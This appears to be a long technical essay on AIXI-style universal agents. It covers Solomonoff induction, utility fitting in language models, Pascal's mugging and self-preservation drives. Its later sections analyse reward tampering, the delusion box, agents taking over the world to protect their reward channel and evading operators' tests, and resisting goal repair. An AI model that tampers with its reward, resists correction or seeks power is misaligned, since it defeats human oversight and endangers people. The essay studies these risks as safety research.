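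This combines two notions of simplicity in one formula. The length of the model's description adds a fixed penalty, while the learning coefficient $\lambda$ sets a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. With enough data, a long program for a model with a low $\lambda$ can therefore score better than a short program for a model with a high $\lambda$, if both fit equally well.

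The theorem shows that Solomonoff's predictor can match Bayesian learning with a neural network. It does not show the reverse, that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. It also concerns exact Bayesian averaging over the network's parameters, while ordinary training finds a single setting. The proof requires the model to assign every possible observation a probability of at least some fixed positive number.

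### When does "approximation" mean something?

Sterkenburg objects to describing machine learning as an approximation to Solomonoff induction at all. The usual approximations limit the length or running time of the programs in the sum, and come closer to $M$ as the limits rise. But he argues that any computable predictor counts as such an approximation under a suitable choice of universal machine and limits.

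A foolish predictor can be an early stage of a genuine approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a predictor always gives a 1 a probability of 99 percent, whatever it has seen. We can design a machine that runs this predictor immediately but waits a billion steps before running anything else. The machine is still universal because it eventually runs every program. With a limit of a billion steps, it runs only this predictor. Raising the limit would gradually recover Solomonoff's full predictor for this machine.

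The label would therefore have fitted whatever methods the field had developed. Some researchers may have been trying to approximate Solomonoff induction, but that only describes their motives. The label is also weak as advice, because it does not specify which universal machine to use or which of two approximations will predict better with limited data. Every computable approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. In Sterkenburg's view, little remains beyond the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Adding a preference for simplicity does not help, because every predictor favours what is simple in some language.

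The best reply is that a specific, measured bias can be informative without the label. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with an existing compression method rather than one designed to fit their networks, so the networks could have failed to follow it. They also studied networks whose bias weakens when the random parameters are larger. After training on simple functions, the networks with the weaker bias made more mistakes on new inputs. This supports the causal claim that this kind of bias helps networks generalise on this kind of data, which doesn't require a universal prior.

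Sterkenburg accepts much of this. He calls the match between the networks' prior and real data "interesting and possibly significant", but only as a starting point for asking which data the bias suits. He rejects treating Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for the one true measure of simplicity.

His objection is weaker against Grau-Moya and colleagues, who specified their machine and their limits before training. This gives "approximation" a definite meaning, so one can ask how large the error is. The objection applies fully to the claim about language models in general, because almost any predictor looks close to the ideal if its trained parameters are built into the machine.

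### Fitting a utility function to choices

The other half of the design is expected-utility maximisation. Any deterministic behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, so a useful test must be stricter. One such test is whether a single number for each outcome predicts a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes, including gambles.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested language models in this way. They repeatedly asked a model which of two described outcomes it preferred, in both orders, and fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome. If outcome $x$ has mean utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

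$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability.

The formula makes testable predictions. Suppose all variances are equal and a model chooses A over B, and B over C, 84 percent of the time each. It should then choose A over C about 98 percent of the time. If it often chose C instead, no set of utilities would fit all three results. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 2 should also be worth as much as a certain outcome with utility 1.

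Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better, and that their choices between gambles came closer to expected utility. This is evidence that the answers have a consistent structure, but weaker evidence that a language model has goals of its own. People largely agree that winning money is better than losing it and that a small injury is better than a large one, so a model that had only learned to imitate their answers would also have fairly consistent preferences.

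The forced choice also hides failures of completeness. Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would still have to name one. If a model always picked the option listed first, averaging over both orders would show it choosing each option half the time, and the fitted utilities would be equal. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, researchers could add a dollar to one option and see whether the model now prefers it. They could also let the model decline to choose, or fit the utilities with one wording and test them on another.

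Even if utilities perfectly fit a model's answers to such questions, they would describe only its answers. To show that the same utilities guide its actions, researchers would have to use them to predict what the model does in tasks where it can affect the outcomes and isn't asked what it prefers.

### Trained policies and explicit calculation

AIXI keeps its explicit hypotheses about the world separate from its goals. If someone changed its utility function, its behaviour would change in every situation without further training.

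A trained network is more directly a policy, since it maps the history to probabilities for the next token or action. Training strengthens whatever computations led to low loss or high reward. The network doesn't need separate parts for beliefs and utilities, though training might produce them. Reward shapes the parameters during training, but the finished network need not calculate or even receive it.

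The example of the safe and risky levers shows how learning a rule differs from computing expected utility. With a safe reward of 0.5, testing the risky lever is worthwhile if more than four rounds remain. A network could learn this rule from examples without ever calculating an expected value. If the safe reward rose to 0.7, testing would be worthwhile only with ten or more rounds left. An agent that computes expected utility would adjust immediately, but a network that had only learned the old rule would still test the risky lever with six rounds left.

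Grau-Moya and colleagues found a gap of this kind in prediction. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers predicted poorly and the LSTMs did better. Context-tree weighting applies the same explicit rule at any length. Two systems can therefore make nearly identical predictions in familiar conditions but different ones in unfamiliar conditions, because only one of them carries out the Bayesian calculation.

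Language models can also write out probabilities and utilities before they act, which brings them closer to explicit planning. But the network still produces this calculation one token at a time and may not act on the result. Whether a model acts as an expected-utility maximiser therefore depends on how reliably its actions change when the numbers in the calculation change.

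## Does expected utility stay well defined?

Solomonoff induction can average over infinitely many hypotheses because no hypothesis gives an observation a probability above 1. Utilities need not have any such ceiling. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of people who live happy lives. Suppose also that, for every $n$, some hypothesis with weight $2^{-n}$ implies that the agent's next action will create $4^n$ of them. Its contribution to the expected utility is

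$$2^{-n}\times 4^n = 2^n .$$

The first ten contributions add up to 2,046, the first twenty to about 2.1 million, and the total grows without limit. If every action has infinite expected utility, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the odd-numbered hypotheses assign harm instead of benefit, the running total goes −2, 2, −6, 10, −22 and never converges, so expected utility is undefined.

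Expected utility is well defined for AIXI in its usual form because its rewards have a fixed range and it either has a limited lifetime or discounts the future. It can become undefined when we replace the rewards with a utility function that has no upper or lower limit.

### Short programs for huge numbers

A steeper prior would fix the example. With weights of $8^{-n}$, the contributions shrink to $2^{-n}$ and add up to 1. But the utility under a hypothesis can be far larger than $4^n$. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, $3\uparrow3$ is $3^3$, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated powers, so $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{27}$, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of 3s with that many levels. A short program can define each of these numbers, and adding another arrow makes the program only a few bits longer.

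No computable formula for the weights can make them shrink as fast as $B(n)$ grows, where $B(n)$ is the largest number that any program of up to $n$ bits prints before it halts. Let $f$ be any computable function, however fast it grows. A program that contains the code for $f$ and the number $n$ can print $f(n)+1$. If the code takes 500 bits and $n$ is 1,000, the whole program takes about 520 bits. This is within the 1,000-bit limit, so $B(1{,}000)$ is larger than $f(1{,}000)$. The same argument works for every larger $n$.

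If a rule computes a hypothesis's weight from the hypothesis's code, then the factor by which it reduces the weight is a computable function of that code. Some hypotheses therefore involve utilities too large for the reduction to offset.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc turned this argument into a theorem. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considered an agent that gives an unknown function one input and values the output. If the agent's utility function is computable, the expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that interact repeatedly with an environment.

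The later theorem assumes that every computable environment has positive probability. The probabilities may be uncomputable, but a program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on each one from the environment's code. A prior that gives the $i$th program a weight of at least $c2^{-i}$, for some constant $c > 0$, satisfies this.

The utility function must depend only on the sequence of percepts. De Blanc considers this the most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends but not about the people themselves. The utility function need not be computable, but some program must be able to certify arbitrarily high utilities from the beginnings of percept sequences. For example, the utility could be the number of 1s the agent receives before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. A program that reads a million 1s and then a 0 can certify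 that the utility is a million.

The proof builds an environment from each program that prints a large number $N$. The environment first repeats the percepts the agent has received. It then runs the program to get $N$, searches for a continuation with a certified utility of at least $N$, and shows it to the agent. These instructions add only a limited amount to the program's code, so the environment's utility grows like $B(n)$, while its weight has a computable lower bound. Infinitely many of these environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge.

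Experience doesn't help. These environments assign probability 1 to everything the agent has seen so far, so Bayes' rule never lowers their weights.

By the theorem, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined if the utility function is unbounded only above, and undefined if it is unbounded in both directions. Subtracting two policies' utilities one environment at a time doesn't make them comparable. The environments in the proof cancel out because they give the same prize whatever the agent does, but other computable environments give the prize only for pulling the left lever, or only for pulling the right one, so the sum of the differences doesn't converge either.

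Without the assumption about percepts, the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility may still diverge. In the first example, the expected number of happy people diverged, even though that number depends on the world rather than on the agent's percepts. De Blanc notes that convergence would then depend on the particular utility function.

Expected utility converges for some unbounded utility functions. One example is an agent that values percept sequences by their Kolmogorov complexity. If the agent follows a simple policy, an environment with an $n$-bit program can produce a sequence with a complexity of only about $n$ bits. The contributions to expected utility are then about $n\,2^{-n}$, which add up to 2. This utility function is uncomputable, and few people would want an agent to pursue it.

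### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007) gave the problem its best-known form in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our simulated universe to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people. The story takes many bits to specify, so its prior probability is tiny. But the number of victims is so large that the expected number of deaths is still enormous. An agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved would apparently have to pay.

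Numbers that are merely large don't have this effect. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers an offer to save a googol ($10^{100}$) lives. If the hypothesis that the offer is real takes more than 332 bits to describe, its prior is low enough to cancel the googol, because $2^{-332}$ is about $10^{-100}$. Cancelling a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) would take more than a googol bits, although the number can be defined in one line. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Nick Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a quintillion ($10^{18}$) days of happiness, misses the point, because he would simply give the mugger's claim a probability below one in a quintillion.

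One objection is that the stranger might instead kill the people only if the agent pays, which would offset the original threat. A rough balance is probably enough for AIXI on an ordinary programming language, because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. But with a googolplex lives at stake, the two probabilities would have to match to about a googol decimal places. Even a difference of one part in $10^{1{,}000}$ would outweigh everything on Earth. The stranger's words are also evidence, however weak, about which possibility is more likely.

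The problem arises even without the stranger. A universal prior already gives some probability to every such hypothesis, so an agent with an unbounded utility function would face the problem even in ordinary choices, such as what to have for breakfast.

### Limiting the utilities

De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest remedy. If no outcome is worth more than 1, a hypothesis with probability $10^{-30}$ can add at most $10^{-30}$ to any action's value.

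A drawback of bounding utility is that the agent becomes almost indifferent to improvements near the ceiling. Suppose the utility of saving $N$ lives is $N/(N+10^{12})$. Saving $10^{15}$ lives has a utility of about 0.999, and saving more can never raise it above 1. An agent that had already saved $10^{15}$ people would refuse any gamble with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of losing them all, even if the gamble would otherwise save a googolplex more. People who think each additional life matters as much as the first will find this unacceptable. The ceiling also has to be fairly low, because if it were $10^{50}$ times the value of one life, a mugger with a $10^{-40}$ chance of telling the truth could still dominate the decision.

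*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Robert Aumann's independent argument for a ceiling on utility. If utilities were unbounded, then for any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, there would be some prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of getting it, and a bad outcome otherwise. The paper agrees that this counts against unbounded utilities but instead proposes letting a long and happy life have infinite utility. Nothing is then infinitely better than such a life, but the agent no longer satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

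Continuity also supports a ceiling on utility if we apply it to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. A lottery that gives a utility of $4^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, for every positive integer $n$, has infinite expected utility. Even a one-in-a-googol chance of playing it would be better than any ordinary outcome, which violates continuity.

Discounting works only if each cycle's utility is already bounded. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total cannot exceed 100. But if a single percept can be worth any amount, a hypothesis can predict a percept worth $B(n)$ in the next cycle, before the discount has any effect. Discounting also has a moral drawback when the utilities represent people's welfare. At a factor of 0.99, a disaster 1,000 cycles away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as one today.

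### Changing the probabilities

Robin Hanson proposed a penalty on hypotheses in which one agent controls the fate of many others. If a world contains a googolplex people, at most a few of them can each be mainly responsible for what happens to the rest. Someone who doesn't know which person they are should therefore think it extremely unlikely that they are one of the few. If the penalty for affecting $X$ people is $1/X$, it cancels the $X$ lives in the promise, so only the complexity of the mugger's story and the evidence for it matter. The sum then converges, and de Blanc's theorem no longer applies because no program can compute a suitable lower bound on the weights from the hypotheses' codes.

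This penalty can prevent an agent from learning. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky and still fails to persuade the agent. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take about three googol bits of evidence, and the chance that the agent's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is always far greater than one in a googolplex. The agent would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fits all the data if it implied that we could have a googolplex descendants.

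The penalty causes no such trouble on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived might determine whether the future contains $10^{80}$ centuries of life. He puts the prior probability of being in that position at about $10^{-68}$, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. He finds the resulting attitude to muggers odd but knows of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and leverage. Hanson's reasoning applies most naturally to numbers of people. A mugger could instead offer the victim a googolplex years of happiness, and it's less clear why that should be just as improbable.

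*Pascal's Mugging* also discusses penalizing hypotheses for the computing time or memory they require, as in the speed priors. If simulating a person takes at least one step, dividing a hypothesis's weight by its running time cancels the number of people it simulates. But such a prior would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since simulating a backdrop takes much less computation than simulating real galaxies.

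A more direct version lowers the prior probability of any outcome as its utility rises. The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, but concedes that the agent would still take some long-shot gambles. For example, even if the sum converges, the agent could still prefer a one in a million chance of saving ten million people to saving nine for certain. It is also suspicious to make a belief less probable because acting on it would be inconvenient, whereas Hanson's penalty at least comes with a reason why large effects should be rare.

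The agent could instead ignore any outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as $10^{-20}$. Only finitely many separate outcomes can be above the threshold, so the sum converges if their utilities are finite. But the rule depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Every sequence of 100 coin flips has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so an agent that listed the sequences separately would ignore all of them. An agent with a threshold of one in a billion could also ignore a one-in-ten-billion risk of death each time it arose. If it took that risk ten billion times, it would have a 63 percent chance of dying. The rule also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, since the agent may prefer X to Y but be indifferent between tiny chances of them.

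The threshold would have to affect only the agent's decisions. If the agent deleted every hypothesis with a prior weight below $10^{-20}$, it could never learn to predict a world whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits.

### Missing probability as death

Bounded utilities remove the infinities, but we still have to decide what the probability missing from AIXI's semimeasure is worth.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. An agent chooses each action after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a similar interpretation, in which the whole world may end, along with the agent.

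The usual formula for AIXI multiplies each reward by its probability and adds up the results, so the missing probability contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this sum behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 in every cycle. This value follows from leaving death out of the sum rather than from a deliberate choice.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.3 per cycle, or jump off a cliff, which ends the interaction. With the discount as the weights, the average rewards are

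$$\text{stay: } 0.3, \qquad \text{jump: } 0,$$

so the agent stays. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the range runs from −1 to 0:

$$\text{stay: } -0.7, \qquad \text{jump: } 0 .$$

The agent jumps. Subtracting the same number from every outcome normally doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser chooses, because all the options fall by the same amount. Here the value of staying falls by 1, but the value of jumping remains 0 because there are no rewards after death to subtract from. If we included death explicitly and lowered its reward to −1 as well, the agent would stay.

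If rewards are never negative and some action leads to a positive expected reward, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action when one is available. With rewards ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, it would prefer death whenever it expected its rewards to average less than zero. Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself. This drive is separate from the tendency to survive in order to collect more reward, which an agent can have even if its designers give death an explicit value.

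They tentatively propose using the setting as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of continuing to improve itself, and nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger this. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that it would be difficult to give it a safe way to destroy itself. The agent would have no reason to prefer the safe way to one that also killed people, unless its rewards reflected the difference before it died.

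### What AIXI learns about dying

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death without ever observing its own death. Suppose the true environment has a 1 percent risk of death in each cycle, and an alternative environment is safe but otherwise identical. Only death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.99, so after 1,000 cycles those odds have fallen by a factor of about 23,000.

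Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk it faces on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If half of all agents lived in a safe environment and half in one with a constant 1 percent risk of death per cycle, nearly all those still alive after 1,000 cycles would be in the safe one. An agent in the risky environment would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving long enough to become this confident. The practical danger is greater with rare risks, since an agent may survive a long time and become careless about a risk that remains.

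The agent's estimate of the risk of death falls only for risks it takes. An AIXI that never jumps off the cliff gets no evidence about whether the fall would kill it, so it may keep believing that the fall would be fatal. It becomes certain that it will keep living, but not that it is immortal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter alternatively interpret missing probability as ignorance. The semimeasure then corresponds to a set of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set. This set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each distribution in the set divides the missing probability among possible futures differently.

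To get a single number from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db ,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least $b$. Ordinary expected utility has the same formula. Instead of multiplying each outcome by its probability, we divide utility into layers and count each layer in proportion to the probability of reaching it.

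Suppose every possible future has a utility of 2, 5 or 10. The semimeasure gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.1 is missing. Some future must occur, and every future is worth at least 2, so the first 2 units count in full. The next 3 units require a future worth 5 or more, which has a probability of 0.8. The last 5 units require the best future, with a probability of 0.5. The Choquet integral is therefore

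$$2\times1 + 3\times0.8 + 5\times0.5 = 6.9 .$$

We get the same answer by giving all the missing probability to the worst future, since $0.2\times2+0.3\times5+0.5\times10$ is also 6.9. In general, the Choquet integral for these semimeasures equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. Treating the missing probability as death with a utility of 0 gives 6.7. Rescaling the three probabilities to add up to one gives about 7.4.

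With the Choquet integral, the agent's choices also don't depend on where zero is on the utility scale. Suppose the agent can choose between this gamble and a guaranteed utility of 7.2. It takes the guaranteed 7.2 on both the death reading and the Choquet reading. If we subtract 10 from every utility, the guaranteed option becomes −2.8. The gamble's value becomes −2.3 on the death reading, so the agent switches to it. On the Choquet reading it becomes −3.1, so the agent still takes the guaranteed option.

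The two readings agree for ordinary AIXI when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then a reward of zero forever. AIXI's usual behaviour therefore doesn't settle which is right.

The two readings differ in how easy their values are to compute. As a program approximates the semimeasure from below, it fills in missing probability. On the Choquet reading, this probability moves from the worst future to one that is at least as good, so the estimated value of a policy never falls. On the death reading with negative rewards, the probability moves from an outcome worth 0 to a worse one, so the estimate falls, and in general no program can approximate the value from below. Wyeth and Hutter point out that being able to approximate the Choquet value from below doesn't make AIXI's near-optimal actions any easier to compute. It can help in proving that AIXItl converges,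 since that algorithm relies on provable lower bounds.

The death reading can represent more attitudes to an ending than the Choquet reading can. The designer can assign any utility to each history that stops, so a peaceful end after a long life can be worth more than an early one. Giving every ending the utility of its worst continuation reproduces the Choquet values. But no Choquet integral of this kind can represent the preference of an agent that would rather die than suffer forever, because that agent values an ending above its worst continuation.

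On the death reading, an agent cannot express ignorance, because every failure to predict counts as a real event in the world. Suppose a forecasting program predicts the weather well until 1 January 2000 and then stops because of a faulty date calculation. An agent that gives this program some weight must then give the same weight to the world ending that day.

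## Would the agent seize control of its reward?

AIXI maximises a reward number that arrives with its observations. The people who send the number use it to report on what they care about, such as a cured patient or a well-played game. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would take control of the channel that carries its reward, and so would not do what its users were trying to teach it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) made the argument more precise in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They claim that an agent can never separate the number from the outcome it represents, and that this gives the agent a reason to interfere with its own reward.

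### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward.

So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can therefore explain its history with a box model, in which reward is the number on the box, or a camera model, in which reward is the number the camera sees. The models predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it.

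A simplicity prior need not favour the box model. Both models have to simulate the room, the box, the camera and whatever affects the display. They differ only in where they read the reward, and neither place is obviously easier to specify. If the box model were 10 bits shorter, it would start with 1,024 times the weight of the camera model. Ordinary experience would never change that ratio, because the two models predict the same rewards.

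Suppose useful work earns 0.6 per cycle, and putting up the paper takes a cycle in which the agent does no work and the box shows 0. If the camera model is right, the agent gets 1 in that cycle and in every later one. With a weight of $p = 1/1025$ on the camera model and a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the test is worthwhile if

$$p \times 0.4\,m > (1-p)\times 0.6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > 1{,}536 .$$

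If the box model were 20 bits shorter, the threshold would be about 1.6 million cycles. A machine acting a thousand times a second would pass that within half an hour.

The agent learns about its reward only through the camera, so the test refutes the box model, and no test can refute the camera model.

The best plan is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Suppose the agent's lifetime is a million cycles, and each cycle carries a one-in-a-million chance that something permanently ends the reward. The agent can expect about 63 percent of the maximum reward. Cutting the risk tenfold raises this to 95 percent, and another tenfold cut raises it to 99.5 percent. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the agent has no other use for its resources. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for every joule of usable energy to protect the camera from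 people, asteroids and cosmic rays.

### The six premises

Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the premises of the 2022 paper. In simpler words, they are:

1. An advanced agent can think of at least as many explanations for its observations as a person can.
2. It understands what it could gain or lose by learning something, and acts accordingly.
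3. It has no large prior bias against the explanation in which reward is the signal itself.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

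The argument that an agent would seize control of its reward concerns agents that plan over the long term in a world they have to learn about. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) apply it to AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so Cohen and colleagues expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the world and fix its reward at the maximum, it would find a plan for doing so and carry it out.

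No theorem guarantees that the true hypothesis will dominate in this way. As in Orseau's two-lever example, AIXI might settle for a steady reward of 0.6 and never put up the paper. But anyone relying on AIXI's lack of curiosity has no reason to expect it to stop exploring at a convenient point.

The premise about prior bias may not hold, because it depends on the agent's surroundings. Cohen concedes that it probably fails for an agent that has only ever seen chess. The model "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is much shorter than one that describes the Earth, a computer that simulates chess and the memory cell that stores the result. This difference in length disappears if the agent has to understand the Earth anyway to do its job. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to need that understanding, partly because developers will start from models already trained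 on the real world. For AIXI, the bias also depends on the universal machine. A designer could choose a machine that makes the intended model a thousand bits shorter, but would first have to write that model down.

The premise that the agent can run tests while sacrificing little reward can fail if people are watching. If there were a 10 percent chance that the operators would see the paper and switch the agent off for good, even a test that took no time would lose the agent about 0.06 per cycle of its remaining life, against an expected gain of about 0.0004. No lifetime would be long enough to make the test worthwhile. Cohen replies that the operators would have to prevent every low-sacrifice experiment that an agent far cleverer than they are could think of, which he considers unlikely.

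The agent must also be confident of winning. If cooperation yields a reward of 0.9 per cycle, a successful takeover yields 1 and a failed one yields nothing, a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. Raising the reward for cooperation to 0.99 raises that threshold to 99 percent. The higher reward protects people from an agent of moderate ability but not from one that is nearly certain to win.

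Cohen's estimates, which he deliberately biases towards optimism, also suggest that the middle premises are the weakest. They assume that developers are not trying to avoid the six premises. He gives a 40 percent chance that at least 40 percent of very advanced agents fail to act rationally on the value of learning, a 30 percent chance that at least 30 percent cannot test which model is right without giving up much reward, and a 25 percent chance that at least 35 percent are strongly biased towards the intended model. These are his judgements, based on the argument rather than on data.

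### The delusion box

A decade earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had asked what different universal agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. In their thought experiment, every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can replace the observation with anything. At first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, and they argue for most of their conclusions informally rather than proving them.

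The reward-seeking agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without using the box. Even if we assume that honest work would earn the full 1 in a world without a box, using the box is better when

$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A probability above two thirds is enough for an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work to seize control of its reward. The agent can leave the rest of its observations intact, so it still gets accurate information about the world.

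The goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached some goal, and each cycle of delay halves that value. Suppose the real task takes 20 cycles, but faking the observations with the box takes only 5. The faked success is worth $2^{15}$ times as much, so the agent uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above about 1 in 33,000.

The prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each correct prediction, so it programs the delusion box to output something trivial to predict, such as endless zeros. It can do this long before it understands the world behind the box. If the worlds that contain a delusion box have a total weight of 1/1,000, the agent makes about 10 errors before it learns that there is a box, whereas it could make about 1,000 errors before it learns a particular world with a weight of $2^{-1000}$.

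The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it values observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It already knows what its own program will make the box output, so faked observations teach it nothing. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent, at least once it knows its environment, would not consistently use the box, and suggest that it may be the best design for a general AI.

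This recommendation goes too far. The knowledge-seeking agent works as designed, but few people want only knowledge. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, every hypothesis is a deterministic program, so each coin flip rules out hypotheses holding about half the remaining weight. The agent could value a stream of coin flips as much as a scientific discovery. It would also have no reason to spare anything if it could learn more by taking it apart.

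### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents in this first experiment cannot die, so they lose nothing by using the box. Orseau and Ring's companion paper let agents modify their own code and found that this could make an agent mortal, meaning it could turn itself into something that no longer pursued its utility. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code.

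Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in every cycle in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a special case they consider, the only alternative to the original code is a simpleton that sets the box to output 0 forever. The reward-seeking agent then gets 1 from the box in every cycle in which it has its original code and 0 in every cycle in which it has the simpleton's. These rewards equal the survival agent's utilities, so if both agents know their environment, they behave identically, regardless of the task the reward was supposed to teach.

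The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict between using the box and surviving, because the box keeps them from seeing threats. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids being overwritten, since it has to stay intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone brings it no utility.

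### Rewriting one's own goals

An agent that could change its utility function might choose one that is trivial to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates its future.

An agent that values winning at chess and wins 60 percent of its games might find a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it judges each future by the utility function it will have then, it makes the change, because the new function is worth 1 per game and keeping the original is worth 0.6. If it instead uses its current utility function but ignores how the change would affect its later behaviour, it expects to win 60 percent of its games either way, so it might make the change by accident or for some trivial advantage.

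An agent that uses its current utility function and anticipates its later behaviour will foresee that it would stop trying to win after the change. If it would then win only 5 percent of its games, the change is worth 0.05 by its present standard, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future in this way. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues prove that all its optimal policies are essentially non-modifying along the path the agent actually follows. Its designers therefore don't have to punish self-modification, and doing so might also deter useful changes such as faster code.

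"Harmless" here means that the agent keeps its original goal. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the chess example, the initial utility is the reward received. An agent with that utility would not rewrite its utility function, but it would exploit a bug that set the reward to 1. It would also have a reason to stop its designers from repairing the utility function, because the repair would make the future worse by its current standard.

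### Survival and resources as means

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. The same reasoning applies to staying in operation and gathering resources. Cohen and colleagues summarise his thesis as saying that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position that makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve. A chess player could seek more computing power to win more games, and a gardener could seek more money to buy more land, without either valuing power for its own sake.

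The thesis needs some restriction on the goals, because even sitting still maximises some utility function over histories. It is most plausible for goals that concern the state of the world over a long period. The means to a goal can also lose their value. An AIXI whose rewards are all negative prefers to die, because death implies a reward of zero. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes gains little from a plan that takes years.

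### A sealed room

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, maximises only the reward of the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and communicates by text with a human operator, who types in its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining cycles get a reward of 0. The episode's reward is therefore fixed before the agent's actions can affect anything outside the room, so gaining power over the outside world cannot increase that reward.

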